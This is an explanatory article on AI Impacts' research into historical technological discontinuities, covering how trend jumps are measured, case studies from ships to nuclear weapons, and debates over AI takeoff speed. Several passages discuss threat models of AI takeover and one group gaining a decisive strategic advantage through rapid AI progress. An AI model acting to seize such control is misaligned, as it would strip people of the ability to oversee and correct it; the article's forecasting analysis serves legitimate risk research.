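# AI Impacts: its research on historical discontinuities, analogies and expert opinion about AI progress

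## What AI Impacts is and why it studies sudden progress

AI Impacts is a small research project that gathers evidence on how artificial intelligence will develop and affect the world. Katja Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, founded it in 2014 with Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. AI Impacts publishes its work on a website, a wiki and a blog, and in research reports. Much of this work concerns whether AI will improve in steps small enough for people to follow or make a sudden jump at some point.

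According to AI Impacts, the project grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes through structured arguments and repeated discussion. The founders turned to AI risk when they noticed how little anyone had researched or written down the considerations, even though many decisions, including some of their own, depended on them. They also replaced the structured format, which had proved fragile, with a looser web of linked pages. A donor then paid for a sturdier website, which MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* announced in January 2015.

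Two days before that announcement, Grace (2015) gave the project's two premises in *The AI Impacts Blog*. One is that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter, such as whether we have seven years to prepare or seventy, and whether the transition takes a week or a decade. The other is that existing data and reasoning can improve our guesses about those details. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do about everything a person can do intellectually. Writers differ on the exact threshold, and AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* notes that the term is ambiguous.

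AI Impacts lists six example questions. When will human-level AI come? How fast will progress be around that point, and how much notice will people have? How will it affect the economy? Which technical routes to it are plausible? Will it pursue goals, and if so, what kind? Can anyone say something useful about how today's choices affect the long run? Most of these questions stem from concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. AI Impacts writes for AI researchers, philanthropists who fund research, and policy-makers.

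Grace (2022) called AI Impacts' research "understanding the situation" and contrasted it with intervening, by which she meant technical safety work and policy work. She guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labor went into intervening. She had not measured this, and she was writing a post to attract job applicants, but her argument does not depend on the exact ratio. If the right plan depends on whether AI arrives in five years or a hundred, she argued, somebody should be trying to find out which it is.

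### From AI down to cotton gins

Nobody can answer questions of that size directly, so the project splits them into smaller ones until a researcher can look up the answers. Grace gave an example in 2015. Whether AI is likely to pass human level in a spurt depends partly on whether AI software often makes sudden progress. That leads to the question of when any technology does, and then to why explosives did when nuclear weapons arrived. The blog entries AI Impacts (2015) published on its first day included two on technological leaps, one of them about nuclear weapons. Later questions of this specific kind were odder, such as whether penicillin abruptly changed the course of syphilis and whether there were fairly good cotton gins before Eli Whitney's.

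Each page is meant to open with a conclusion and put the support underneath, so that other pages can build on it and doubtful readers can check it. This design's weakness is that the tractable questions are far removed from the important ones. A fact about cotton gins is of little use to someone planning AI policy until somebody works out the steps that connect them, and Grace admitted in 2022 that many of the trees were very incomplete.

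In the interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace explained why one might study cotton gins rather than AI itself. She said it depends on the claim being tested. If someone says AI will progress fast because it already is, the evidence to examine is AI. If someone says AI will see a huge jump, a natural check is whether things in general see huge jumps, and then whether anything makes AI more prone to them. Other technologies also provide many more cases than the single history of AI. Grace added that machine learning was not her field, so she was worse placed to run projects that needed deep knowledge of it.

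AI Impacts does four kinds of research, which support different kinds of conclusions. It measures trends in quantities such as bridge length over decades or centuries, which can show how often technologies improve suddenly, but not whether AI is a typical technology. It analyzes arguments for expecting sudden progress or catastrophe, which can show which of them rely on an unsupported premise. It also does case studies of particular episodes, such as a technology that people chose not to build. These can establish that something is possible and how it happened, but a few chosen cases are weak evidence of how common it is. Finally, it surveys AI researchers to find out what they believe and how much they disagree. Their answers are evidence about the future only to the extent that they can foresee it.

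### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the AI Impacts glossary, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Other writers use different cutoffs, so the same word can mean quite different things depending on who uses it.

One problem is that both ends of the interval are vague. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by its effects in the physical world. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. In the view she calls fast, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technology that would have taken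 people centuries. In the view she calls slow, the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. She suspects that many skeptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI only modestly speeding up research or keeping it from slowing down.

Takeoff speed can also be measured by world economic output. A common definition counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. But the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while adding little to the economy until it was close to transforming it. GDP would then speed up suddenly even though the technology had improved gradually, so a claim about takeoff speed needs to specify which quantity it refers to.

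Another ambiguity matters more for AI Impacts. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) described the long-running dispute as one between a breakthrough within a small group, which people call fast takeoff, and a continuous acceleration spread more widely. That contrast is about whether progress departs from its past trend, which is a separate question from how quickly it moves.

### Speed is one thing, continuity another

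AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts a progress metric (any quantity that tracks how good a technology is) well above its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. This is different from measuring how fast the technology is improving.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
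| Metric A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Metric B | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 123 | 124 | 125 |

Metric A doubles every year. Its latest gain of 32 units is its largest so far, but it is exactly one year of progress because it continues the doubling trend, so A grows fast without a break. Metric B gains one unit a year until year 4, when one invention adds twenty units at once, equal to twenty years of progress at the earlier rate. This is a large break, but B then goes back to gaining one unit a year.

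Aryeh Englander's post *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, which the Alignment Newsletter summarized, draws this distinction and treats calendar time as a third, separate consideration. A metric that doubles every year grows a millionfold in about twenty years, while one that doubles every month does so in about twenty months. Neither breaks its trend, but people have much less time to respond to the second.

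The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a smooth but fast takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. Every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The post discusses Tom Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

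AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) treats an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI research speeds up its own improvement, as not strictly a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. It grants that the explosion could look much like one to the people living through it. Whether such growth becomes infinite at a finite date depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If a capability's first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on, the times add up to 24 months, so on paper the capability becomes infinite after two years. If the doublings instead take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, dividing 12 by one, two, three, four and so on, growth still outpaces any exponential, but the times add up without limit, so the capability never becomes infinite. Ord (2026),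 in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that modelers have neglected this middle class of growth. He also shows that growth to infinity at a finite date requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly toward zero.

Recent warnings have mostly been about speed. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports on a white paper whose authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. They warn that once AI automates its own development, a year's worth of advances could arrive within weeks. They call this far from certain, since limits on computing, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. In 2018, Christiano thought the continuous acceleration more likely. He now expects very rapid progress very soon, with AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz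 (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. His two positions are compatible, because a continuous acceleration can still be nearly over by the time most people react.

This limits what AI Impacts' historical research can show. If big jumps turn out to be rare, a sudden break in AI progress becomes less likely, but a smooth, fast takeoff remains about as likely as before. The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the similar point that many of the older arguments for a fast, discontinuous takeoff support a fast, continuous one just as well.

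### Why a break would matter

Continuity matters first because it gives warning. Someone watching metric A could have forecast every later value, but someone watching metric B up to year 3 would have forecast 104 for the following year and had no sign that it would be 123. Still, people don't always act on what they can foresee, and they easily get used to gradual change. Victoria Krakovna drew this lesson from COVID-19 in an essay summarized in the Alignment Newsletter. She argued that many countries had warning signs in February 2020 and wasted a month, so a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, disagreed. He expected AI to bring fewer novel problems than the pandemic did and to allow more time for decisions, and he noted that people can stop AI problems from arising at all. His point about time holds only if takeoff lasts for years,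 which the warnings of 2026 contradict.

Continuous progress also gives people a chance to correct mistakes, because weaker systems come before stronger ones and people can study how the weaker ones fail. How much they can correct depends on how long the transition lasts. A smooth takeoff that lasted three weeks would leave almost as little room for repair as a jump. Grace matched preparations to the length of the transition. If it is over before anyone notices, the only useful preparations are those finished beforehand, either technical solutions that provably cover the whole problem or agreements not to trigger the transition. A transition of weeks calls for plans for an immediate response. With years, researchers can try an approach and revise it, and with decades, society can rely on its ordinary methods of building, observing, regulating and fixing.

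The last reason is that sudden progress could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever holds it can impose their will on everyone else. AI Impacts judged in 2018 that such an advantage "arguably" requires some large discontinuity, so how much to plan for it depends on how likely a discontinuity is. The reasoning is that under continuous progress the runner-up has something nearly as good. A day later, Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that she thought somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely.

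How much less likely again depends on the speed of progress. On a metric that doubles every year, a rival six months behind is at about 70% of the leader's level. On one that doubles every month, the same rival is at one sixty-fourth, even though the trend has no break. Cotra has this case in mind when she writes that a six-month lead in AI might become a lead of centuries in weapons. The "arguably" is therefore an important qualification, because a steep enough continuous curve can put a single group far ahead, just as a discontinuity can.

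### Starting from a base rate

To judge how likely a discontinuity is, AI Impacts starts with a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparison class, used as a starting estimate for a new case. In its 2018 page, AI Impacts sets aside what is known about AGI in particular and considers how often large discontinuities occur in technology generally, before turning to arguments that AGI is special. This approach puts the burden of proof on people who expect a discontinuity. Readers who think AGI is too unlike bridges and explosives for the comparison to be informative will want to shift that burden. The choice of comparison class is a matter of judgment that more data on bridges can't settle.

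The starting estimate must also be specific to human-level performance. Grace pointed out to Filan that a technology is much more likely to jump at some time in its history than at one particular level of performance. Suppose, for illustration, that one technology in five has a large jump at some point, and that a jump in AI would be equally likely at each of twenty levels, including human level. The chance of a jump at human level is then one in a hundred.

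Estimating this kind of base rate requires a collection of past cases, and the project advertised for them. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the project would pay between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example of abrupt technological change. Such an appeal attracts suspected jumps and leaves out ordinary technologies, so it is better for learning what large jumps look like than for counting how often they happen.

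## How a break in a technological trend is measured

AI Impacts collected and measured its cases between 2015 and 2019. Several people did the work and their methods varied, so in 2019 they tried to make the collection consistent. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. Researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, chose metrics for them, gathered the history of each metric and decided what trend it showed. Then they calculated how many years of progress each new value represented, and judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for a departure from it to mean much. Every step except the calculation takes judgment, and most of the doubts about the results come from those steps.

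### Finding cases and choosing metrics

The project gathered around ninety suggestions. Researchers thought of some and found others by searching Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes. More came from acquaintances, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from the bounties. AI Impacts (2015) asked for sourced entries that named one development and one metric it had abruptly advanced, ideally by more than twenty times a normal year's progress in less than a year. It preferred broad metrics, such as the adoption of a whole category of software rather than of one version of a program. The bounty offer closed in November 2016. At the end of 2019, work on around fifty suggestions was still unstarted or unfinished.

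Any technology can be measured in many ways. For a cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, one could measure the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, the number of injuries or the value of cotton. A jump in one metric may not appear in the others. Researchers chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data, and the availability of data often determined the choice. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the amount of seltzer a particular grocery store delivered to Grace's street when her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer.

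This freedom raises the number of jumps found, because each extra metric is another chance to find one, and a single invention can produce jumps on several closely related metrics. For this reason, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, considers the number of events that caused jumps more interesting than the number of jumps.

### Data and trend

Some histories came from a single existing dataset. For others, researchers searched online until they thought they had most of the readily available data, with particular attention to the years just before a suspected jump. At each date they recorded the highest value they were confident of. If a value in 1909 was somewhere between 10 and 12, they entered 10, and if they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. This makes an advance look less sudden, but it can make the next one look more sudden because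 that gain is measured from a lower value or a later date.

AI Impacts could sometimes estimate the size of a jump from a partial history. It had no full record of the world's largest ships before the SS *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, but it did have one for the Royal Navy's largest warships. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was only about 4% heavier than the Navy's largest. The world record can never have been below the Navy's, and the two were nearly equal by then, so the world record cannot have grown much faster than the Navy's. The Navy's rate of growth therefore gives a rough minimum for the size of the jump.

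A data point can be compared with a trend only if at least two points come before it. AI Impacts researchers estimated the trend from those earlier points and reconsidered it with each new point. They treated a trend as linear (growing by the same amount each year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage each year) unless it was very clearly something else. They usually treated curves that did not bend upward as linear, and they leaned toward exponential in unclear cases. After two discontinuities in a row, they generally recognized a new, faster period of growth and started a new trend at the third point.

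After choosing the trend's shape and starting date, AI Impacts calculated the average rate between the first and last points of the period instead of fitting a line through all the points. An error in the period's first value therefore affects every later result.

### Sizing the jump

The size of a jump is the number of years of past progress that the new value represents, minus the number of years that actually passed. In AI Impacts' own example, a metric that has been gaining 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years of progress, so the jump is 95 years. For a linear trend with a yearly gain of *r*, the rule amounts to

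size = (new value − value expected at that date) / *r*

For an exponential trend that grows by a fraction *g* each year, logarithms turn constant percentage growth into equal yearly steps:

size = log(new value / value expected at that date) / log(1 + *g*)

Suppose a metric stands at 100, has been gaining 2 a year, and reaches 160 five years later. The linear trend would have put it at 110, and the extra 50 units make a jump of 25 years' progress. If the metric had instead been growing by 2% a year, going from 100 to 160 would have taken 23.7 years, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of about 19 years.

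An exponential trend generally gives a smaller jump than a linear one. If a straight line and an exponential curve pass through the same two points, the curve is higher after the second point, so it reaches the level of any new record sooner. Favoring the exponential trend in unclear cases therefore lowers the number of jumps counted.

Subtracting the elapsed years also lowers the measured size of a discontinuity. If the metric had stayed at 100 for thirty years and then risen to 160 all at once, the linear jump would still be zero, because the earlier trend predicted a rise of 60 units over those thirty years.

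AI Impacts reports every jump of at least ten years, which it calls a substantial discontinuity. Jumps of less than a hundred years are moderate, and those of a hundred years or more are large. Discover reported both cutoffs in September 2015, when AI Impacts had listed only two large examples, so AI Impacts did not pick them to suit its final results. The cutoffs are still arbitrary round numbers, and any cutoff produces near misses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that AI progress had sped up 1.95-fold in 2024, just short of its cutoff of two.

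### Judging which jumps are clear

The formula gives a number even when the past data are erratic. Three scattered values are enough to define a trend, but a fourth could easily miss it by decades. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust".

Grace made these judgments herself for the 2020 results. She had no numerical rule, only the principle that a jump must be larger to stand clearly outside a more ambiguous trend. She published her judgments in a spreadsheet, so others can dispute them individually. She had corrected enough errors to be sure that more remained. She would not have been surprised if more work added or removed one or two events from her list of ten large, robust ones, but she would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

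### Land speed on one line and on several

Wheel-driven cars held the land speed record until jet-powered cars arrived in 1963 and 1964. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* uses Wikipedia's list of records, which the project did not verify. It finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate when it treats the whole history as one linear trend. Splitting the history into several linear trends gives four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

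Recalculating the figures from the list of records shows where the difference comes from. This table gives speeds in miles per hour and rates in miles per hour per year. The jumps on the split trends match AI Impacts' figures.

| Record | Speed | Gain | Past rate, one line | Jump, one line | Past rate, split trends | Jump, split trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Monster*, October 5, 1964 | 434 | 21 | 5.7 | 4 years | 1.8 | 12 years |
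| *Spirit of America*, October 13, 1964 | 469 | 35 | 6.0 | 6 years | 2.6 | 13 years |
| *ThrustSSC*, September 25, 1997 | 714 | 80 | 7.0 | none | 2.0 | 25 years |
| *ThrustSSC*, October 15, 1997 | 762 | 48 | 6.8 | 7 years | 3.7 | 13 years |

Both versions use the same gains but divide them by different rates of progress. The land speed record rose by an average of 1.8 mph a year between 1939 and early October 1964, compared with 5.7 mph a year since 1898. A gain of 21 mph is therefore about 12 years of progress at the recent rate and about 4 at the long-run rate. On October 15, 1964, *Spirit of America* raised the record by another 58 mph, more than either of the two previous gains. This does not count as a jump on the split trends, apparently because two consecutive jumps had already started a new, faster trend.

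The starting date matters just as much for the 1997 record. The figure of 25 years assumes that the trend begins in November 1965, right after the jet cars had made their rapid gains. If it began in October 1964, at 413 mph, the past rate would be nearly 12 mph a year and the September 1997 record would be behind the trend. Splitting a history can thus make the next gain look like a bigger jump if the recent stretch was slow, or a smaller one if it was fast.

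Grace did not settle the question. She thought it arguably made sense to expect short trends to continue when they were as well defined as these, which favors the split version. Either way, she considered changes in the rate of progress more basic than the jumps. Around the second jet car, that rate went from 1.8 to 164 mph a year. A researcher who counted only jumps on the single line would report nothing unusual in this period, even though the record rose by almost half in little over a year.

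### The shape of the trend

Some jumps may appear only because the past trend was assumed to be a straight line or an exponential. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found eleven moderate jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. All of them disappear if one assumes hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at a finite date. But a jump is supposed to be a departure from what a sensible person would have forecast, and the hyperbola was a poor forecast even though it fit the past closely. It implied ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s.

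A statistical test might replace some of this judgment. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing research experiments, uses one called a Chow scan. The scan fits a single line to the logarithm of a measure, then splits the data at each possible date and fits a separate line to each side. The best candidate for a break is the date where splitting improves the fit most, and a simulation estimates how often chance alone would produce such an improvement. One of the paper's measures had a clear break in December 2025. Another had its best candidate at the same date, but chance would produce one that strong about 12% of the time, so the paper kept the single line.

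Such a test would give land speed records a starting date that did not depend on visual judgment. But it needs enough data points on each side of that date, and many of AI Impacts' histories are short. It is also designed to detect a change in the trend, which can happen without any single large advance.

The analyst still has to choose the shape of the trend. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend curves smoothly upward, a standard test that assumes straight segments will almost certainly indicate a break once there are enough data. This happens because two straight lines always fit a curve better than one. A test of this kind could indicate a break in the warship data even if the true trend was a smooth hyperbola.

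### Thin data, slow starts and fast trends

Missing records usually make progress look more sudden. Suppose the metric that went from 100 to 160 in five years really rose by 12 each year. If all five records survive, the first is five years ahead of the old linear trend, and the later ones are less far ahead because the trend is already getting steeper, so no jump reaches ten years. If only the last record survives, the same history contains a jump of 25 years.

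Two cotton gin innovations, in 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years of progress each in the amount of cotton a person could gin in a day. AI Impacts thinks these jumps could easily reflect its ignorance of the period. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 was a jump of only 10 to 25 years. Widely spaced data can also produce apparent jumps. The figures for book production are fifty or a hundred years apart, and a noisy trend with such gaps will sometimes be a century ahead of the best guess by chance.

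The robustness check removes many of these false jumps, but it can also remove real ones that left poor records. Nuño Sempere, who had investigated ship sizes independently, makes this objection in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He gives the example of book prices, which fell sharply after the printing press but which AI Impacts does not count as a large, robust discontinuity. Grace explains that prices had apparently fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment, so the second fall was not unusual in the short history available. Both points can be right. Thin data probably inflate the count of all jumps while causing robust ones to be undercounted, at least for early centuries.

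Metrics that start from zero cause a different problem. Nothing can grow exponentially from zero. A linear trend is possible, but its yearly gain is often so small that it makes the size of an ordinary advance look overstated. If a metric rises from 0 to 0.5 over a century, a device that adds another 0.5 counts as a hundred years of progress. The first device of its kind has no earlier data to compare with, so it isn't counted, which lowers the number of jumps found. Choosing a metric for the device's purpose instead of the device itself avoids some of these problems. For example, the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic can be traced through a long history of ships before the first telegraph cable.

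Fast-moving metrics have the opposite bias. If a metric doubles every year, a new value must be about a thousand times the expected one to count as a ten-year jump. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined the United States finishing a secret AI project costing about a trillion dollars, when the largest known projects cost around $100 million. At the rate AI training was then growing, this ten-thousandfold increase would be a jump of slightly under four years, too small for AI Impacts to report. Years are a better unit for measuring how much earlier than expected something arrived than for measuring how far one group has pulled ahead of the others.

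### The effect of looking for jumps

AI Impacts used bounties to collect suspected jumps, and its researchers then chose metrics that seemed likely to contain them. AI Impacts acknowledges that this makes large discontinuities much more common among its cases than elsewhere, so it treats the share of its trends with a large discontinuity as only a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even this bound could be too low, because researchers examined some trends for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

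Selection also affects comparisons between kinds of technology. Outsiders may spot a jump in building height more easily than one in a laboratory quantity. If so, a larger share of the building cases that reach AI Impacts will contain real jumps, even if both kinds of metric jump equally often.

How much this selection bias matters depends on how the results are used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the investigation to support the claim that large jumps are rare in fields where people work hard to improve something. The bias strengthens that argument, because ordinary technologies should have even fewer jumps than technologies selected for them. Estimating a starting probability of a jump requires a less selective sample.

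Sempere took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not, and he called 12 of the discontinuities big. He guessed that a third of those 12 would be large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. This is far below the 32% of trends in which AI Impacts found such a discontinuity. His method replaces one bias with another, since he relied on quick impressions and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

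In the comments, an AI Impacts researcher explained why the two figures differ. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that turned out to have a large, robust jump, whereas Sempere started with technologies that nobody had singled out. AI Impacts had also investigated eight of his fifty technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Eight cases are too few to support much of a conclusion because, as Sempere replied, a true rate of 32% would produce two or three such jumps about equally often.

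The researcher suspected that even 8% was too high for a single technology. The list ranges from condoms to robotics, and a field as broad as robotics contains so many technologies that at least one will probably jump even if jumps are rare. AI may be better thought of as a broad field too, which would justify a higher starting estimate for a jump somewhere within it. But the researcher added that many such jumps might not matter for safety. For example, a sudden advance in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

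## What 37 historical trends showed

AI Impacts found ten events that each put some metric more than a hundred years ahead of a clear past trend. Five more events caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 put a metric at least ten years ahead, and often more than a hundred, but those trends were so short, sparse or erratic that the gap was not very surprising.

The published counts differ slightly. Grace's 2020 post gives 37 trends at the start and 38 in its summary, and AI Impacts (2015) gives 38 on its wiki page, which it last revised in 2021. The percentages below use 38. The wiki page also mentions 53 events with smaller or less robust jumps, which are the five and the 48 added together. That makes 63 events in total. They caused 88 jumps, because one event can break several trends. Of those 88 jumps, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. The 14 came from these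 ten events:

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump in years, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
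| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | 500 |
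| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The five moderate events were the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009). Their jumps ranged from 19 years for the aircraft to 90 for the Burj Khalifa.

The number of years is a poor measure of an event's importance, because it depends on how slowly the metric was moving beforehand. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020), the longest suspension span grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 meters in 1929, or 3.8 meters a year, and the George Washington Bridge then added more than 500 meters at once. The pyramid's figure is much larger, but the trend behind it is much weaker. The pyramid stood 62.5 meters tall, and AI Impacts had only three earlier data points, spread over thousands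 of years in which the record rose from 5 to 13 meters. Grace judged many other trends too sparse to support a robust jump, so it would be reasonable to drop this one from the list.

The size of the jump made by the *Great Eastern* depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the jump at around 400 years of progress if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years if they were following the hyperbola that fits the Royal Navy's warships. That hyperbola reaches infinite size about that many years after the *Great Eastern*, so the jump could hardly have been larger by this measure. The ship lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years.

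### Crossing the Atlantic

AI Impacts collected the average speeds of the fastest trips that carried, or could have carried, a person across the Atlantic. It found seven jumps in speed, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

| Year | Transport | Knots | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
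| 1919 | Modified bomber, first nonstop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

Two of these exceed a hundred years, but only the 1919 flight counts as robust. The other, Columbus's second voyage, can be compared with very little except his first. AI Impacts attributes the difference between the two voyages to chance, experience and the fact that on the second he was aiming for the place he reached.

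The figure for 1919 can be reconstructed from a linear trend. Between 1841 and 1909 the record speed for passenger liners rose from about 11 knots to 26, or 0.22 knots a year. The flight added 80 knots, which is about 360 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the ten years since the last record leaves 351. An exponential trend through the same records would give a jump of only about 100 years. The flight stands out on either trend, but the exponential one puts it right at the cutoff for a large jump instead of far above it.

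The liner records are fairly complete, because shipping lines sought the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. The aircraft records are less complete. AI Impacts found none for the 15 years before Concorde, so it checked whether a missing record could explain Concorde's jump in speed. The fastest subsonic crossing, in 1979, used a 1965 aircraft. Even if somebody had flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead of the trend.

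Planes gained speed gradually between 1903 and 1919. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been at most six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace explains that by the time they could, in 1919, sixteen years of gradual gains in speed entered the record at once.

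The intercontinental missile was a stricter example of this. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and Grace calculates that one must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest earlier crossing by plane was at 288 knots. She thinks someone who tracked rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast this jump.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, this was a jump in speed equal to two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but a message longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

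### More powerful but no cheaper

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would have the same explosive effect as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder rated about 0.5 around the year 800, and the best chemical explosive before 1945 rated about 1.85, a growth rate of 0.11% a year. Fat Man, the second nuclear bomb the United States used against Japan, rated about 4,500. Reaching that level would have taken almost 7,000 years at the old growth rate and nearly four million years on a linear trend, so the jump is large whichever trend is used.

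In explaining the jump, AI Impacts gives more weight to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei than to the more common explanation, that a chain reaction requires a minimum mass of material. People also usually start building something when it first becomes worth the cost, when it is only slightly better than the alternatives. *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that nuclear weapons were already worth building by the time anyone discovered that they were feasible, so there was no earlier period in which people built marginally useful ones.

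Early nuclear bombs showed no visible jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 with development included. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton, and the equivalent amount of ammonium nitrate about $5,600. These estimates are rough. The conventional prices date from around 1920 and cover only the explosive.

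In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) guessed that progress becomes smoother as a metric gets closer to what people really want, because people search hard for improvements they care about and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. But she noted that nuclear weapons might be an exception. One nuclear bomb needs one plane, whereas the same explosive power in ordinary bombs needs many planes and crews, so the full cost of an attack may have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive didn't.

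### A new material and a new rate

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the record from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. The 1986 material, a ceramic instead of the usual metal alloy, therefore surprised theorists, but it was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend. A related ceramic reached 93 kelvin the next year. At the old rate, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 140 years.

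Afterward the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, so the jump also started a much faster trend. That trend did not last at ordinary pressure, where the record reached 133 kelvin in 1993. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that it stayed there until physicists at the University of Houston achieved 151 kelvin. That gain took 33 years, but would have taken about three at 5.7 kelvin a year.

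### Penicillin and syphilis

Some famous advances produced no jump in the data. AI Impacts examined syphilis because penicillin was a celebrated drug and treating syphilis was one of its main uses. It found no jump of even ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, or in reported cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely.

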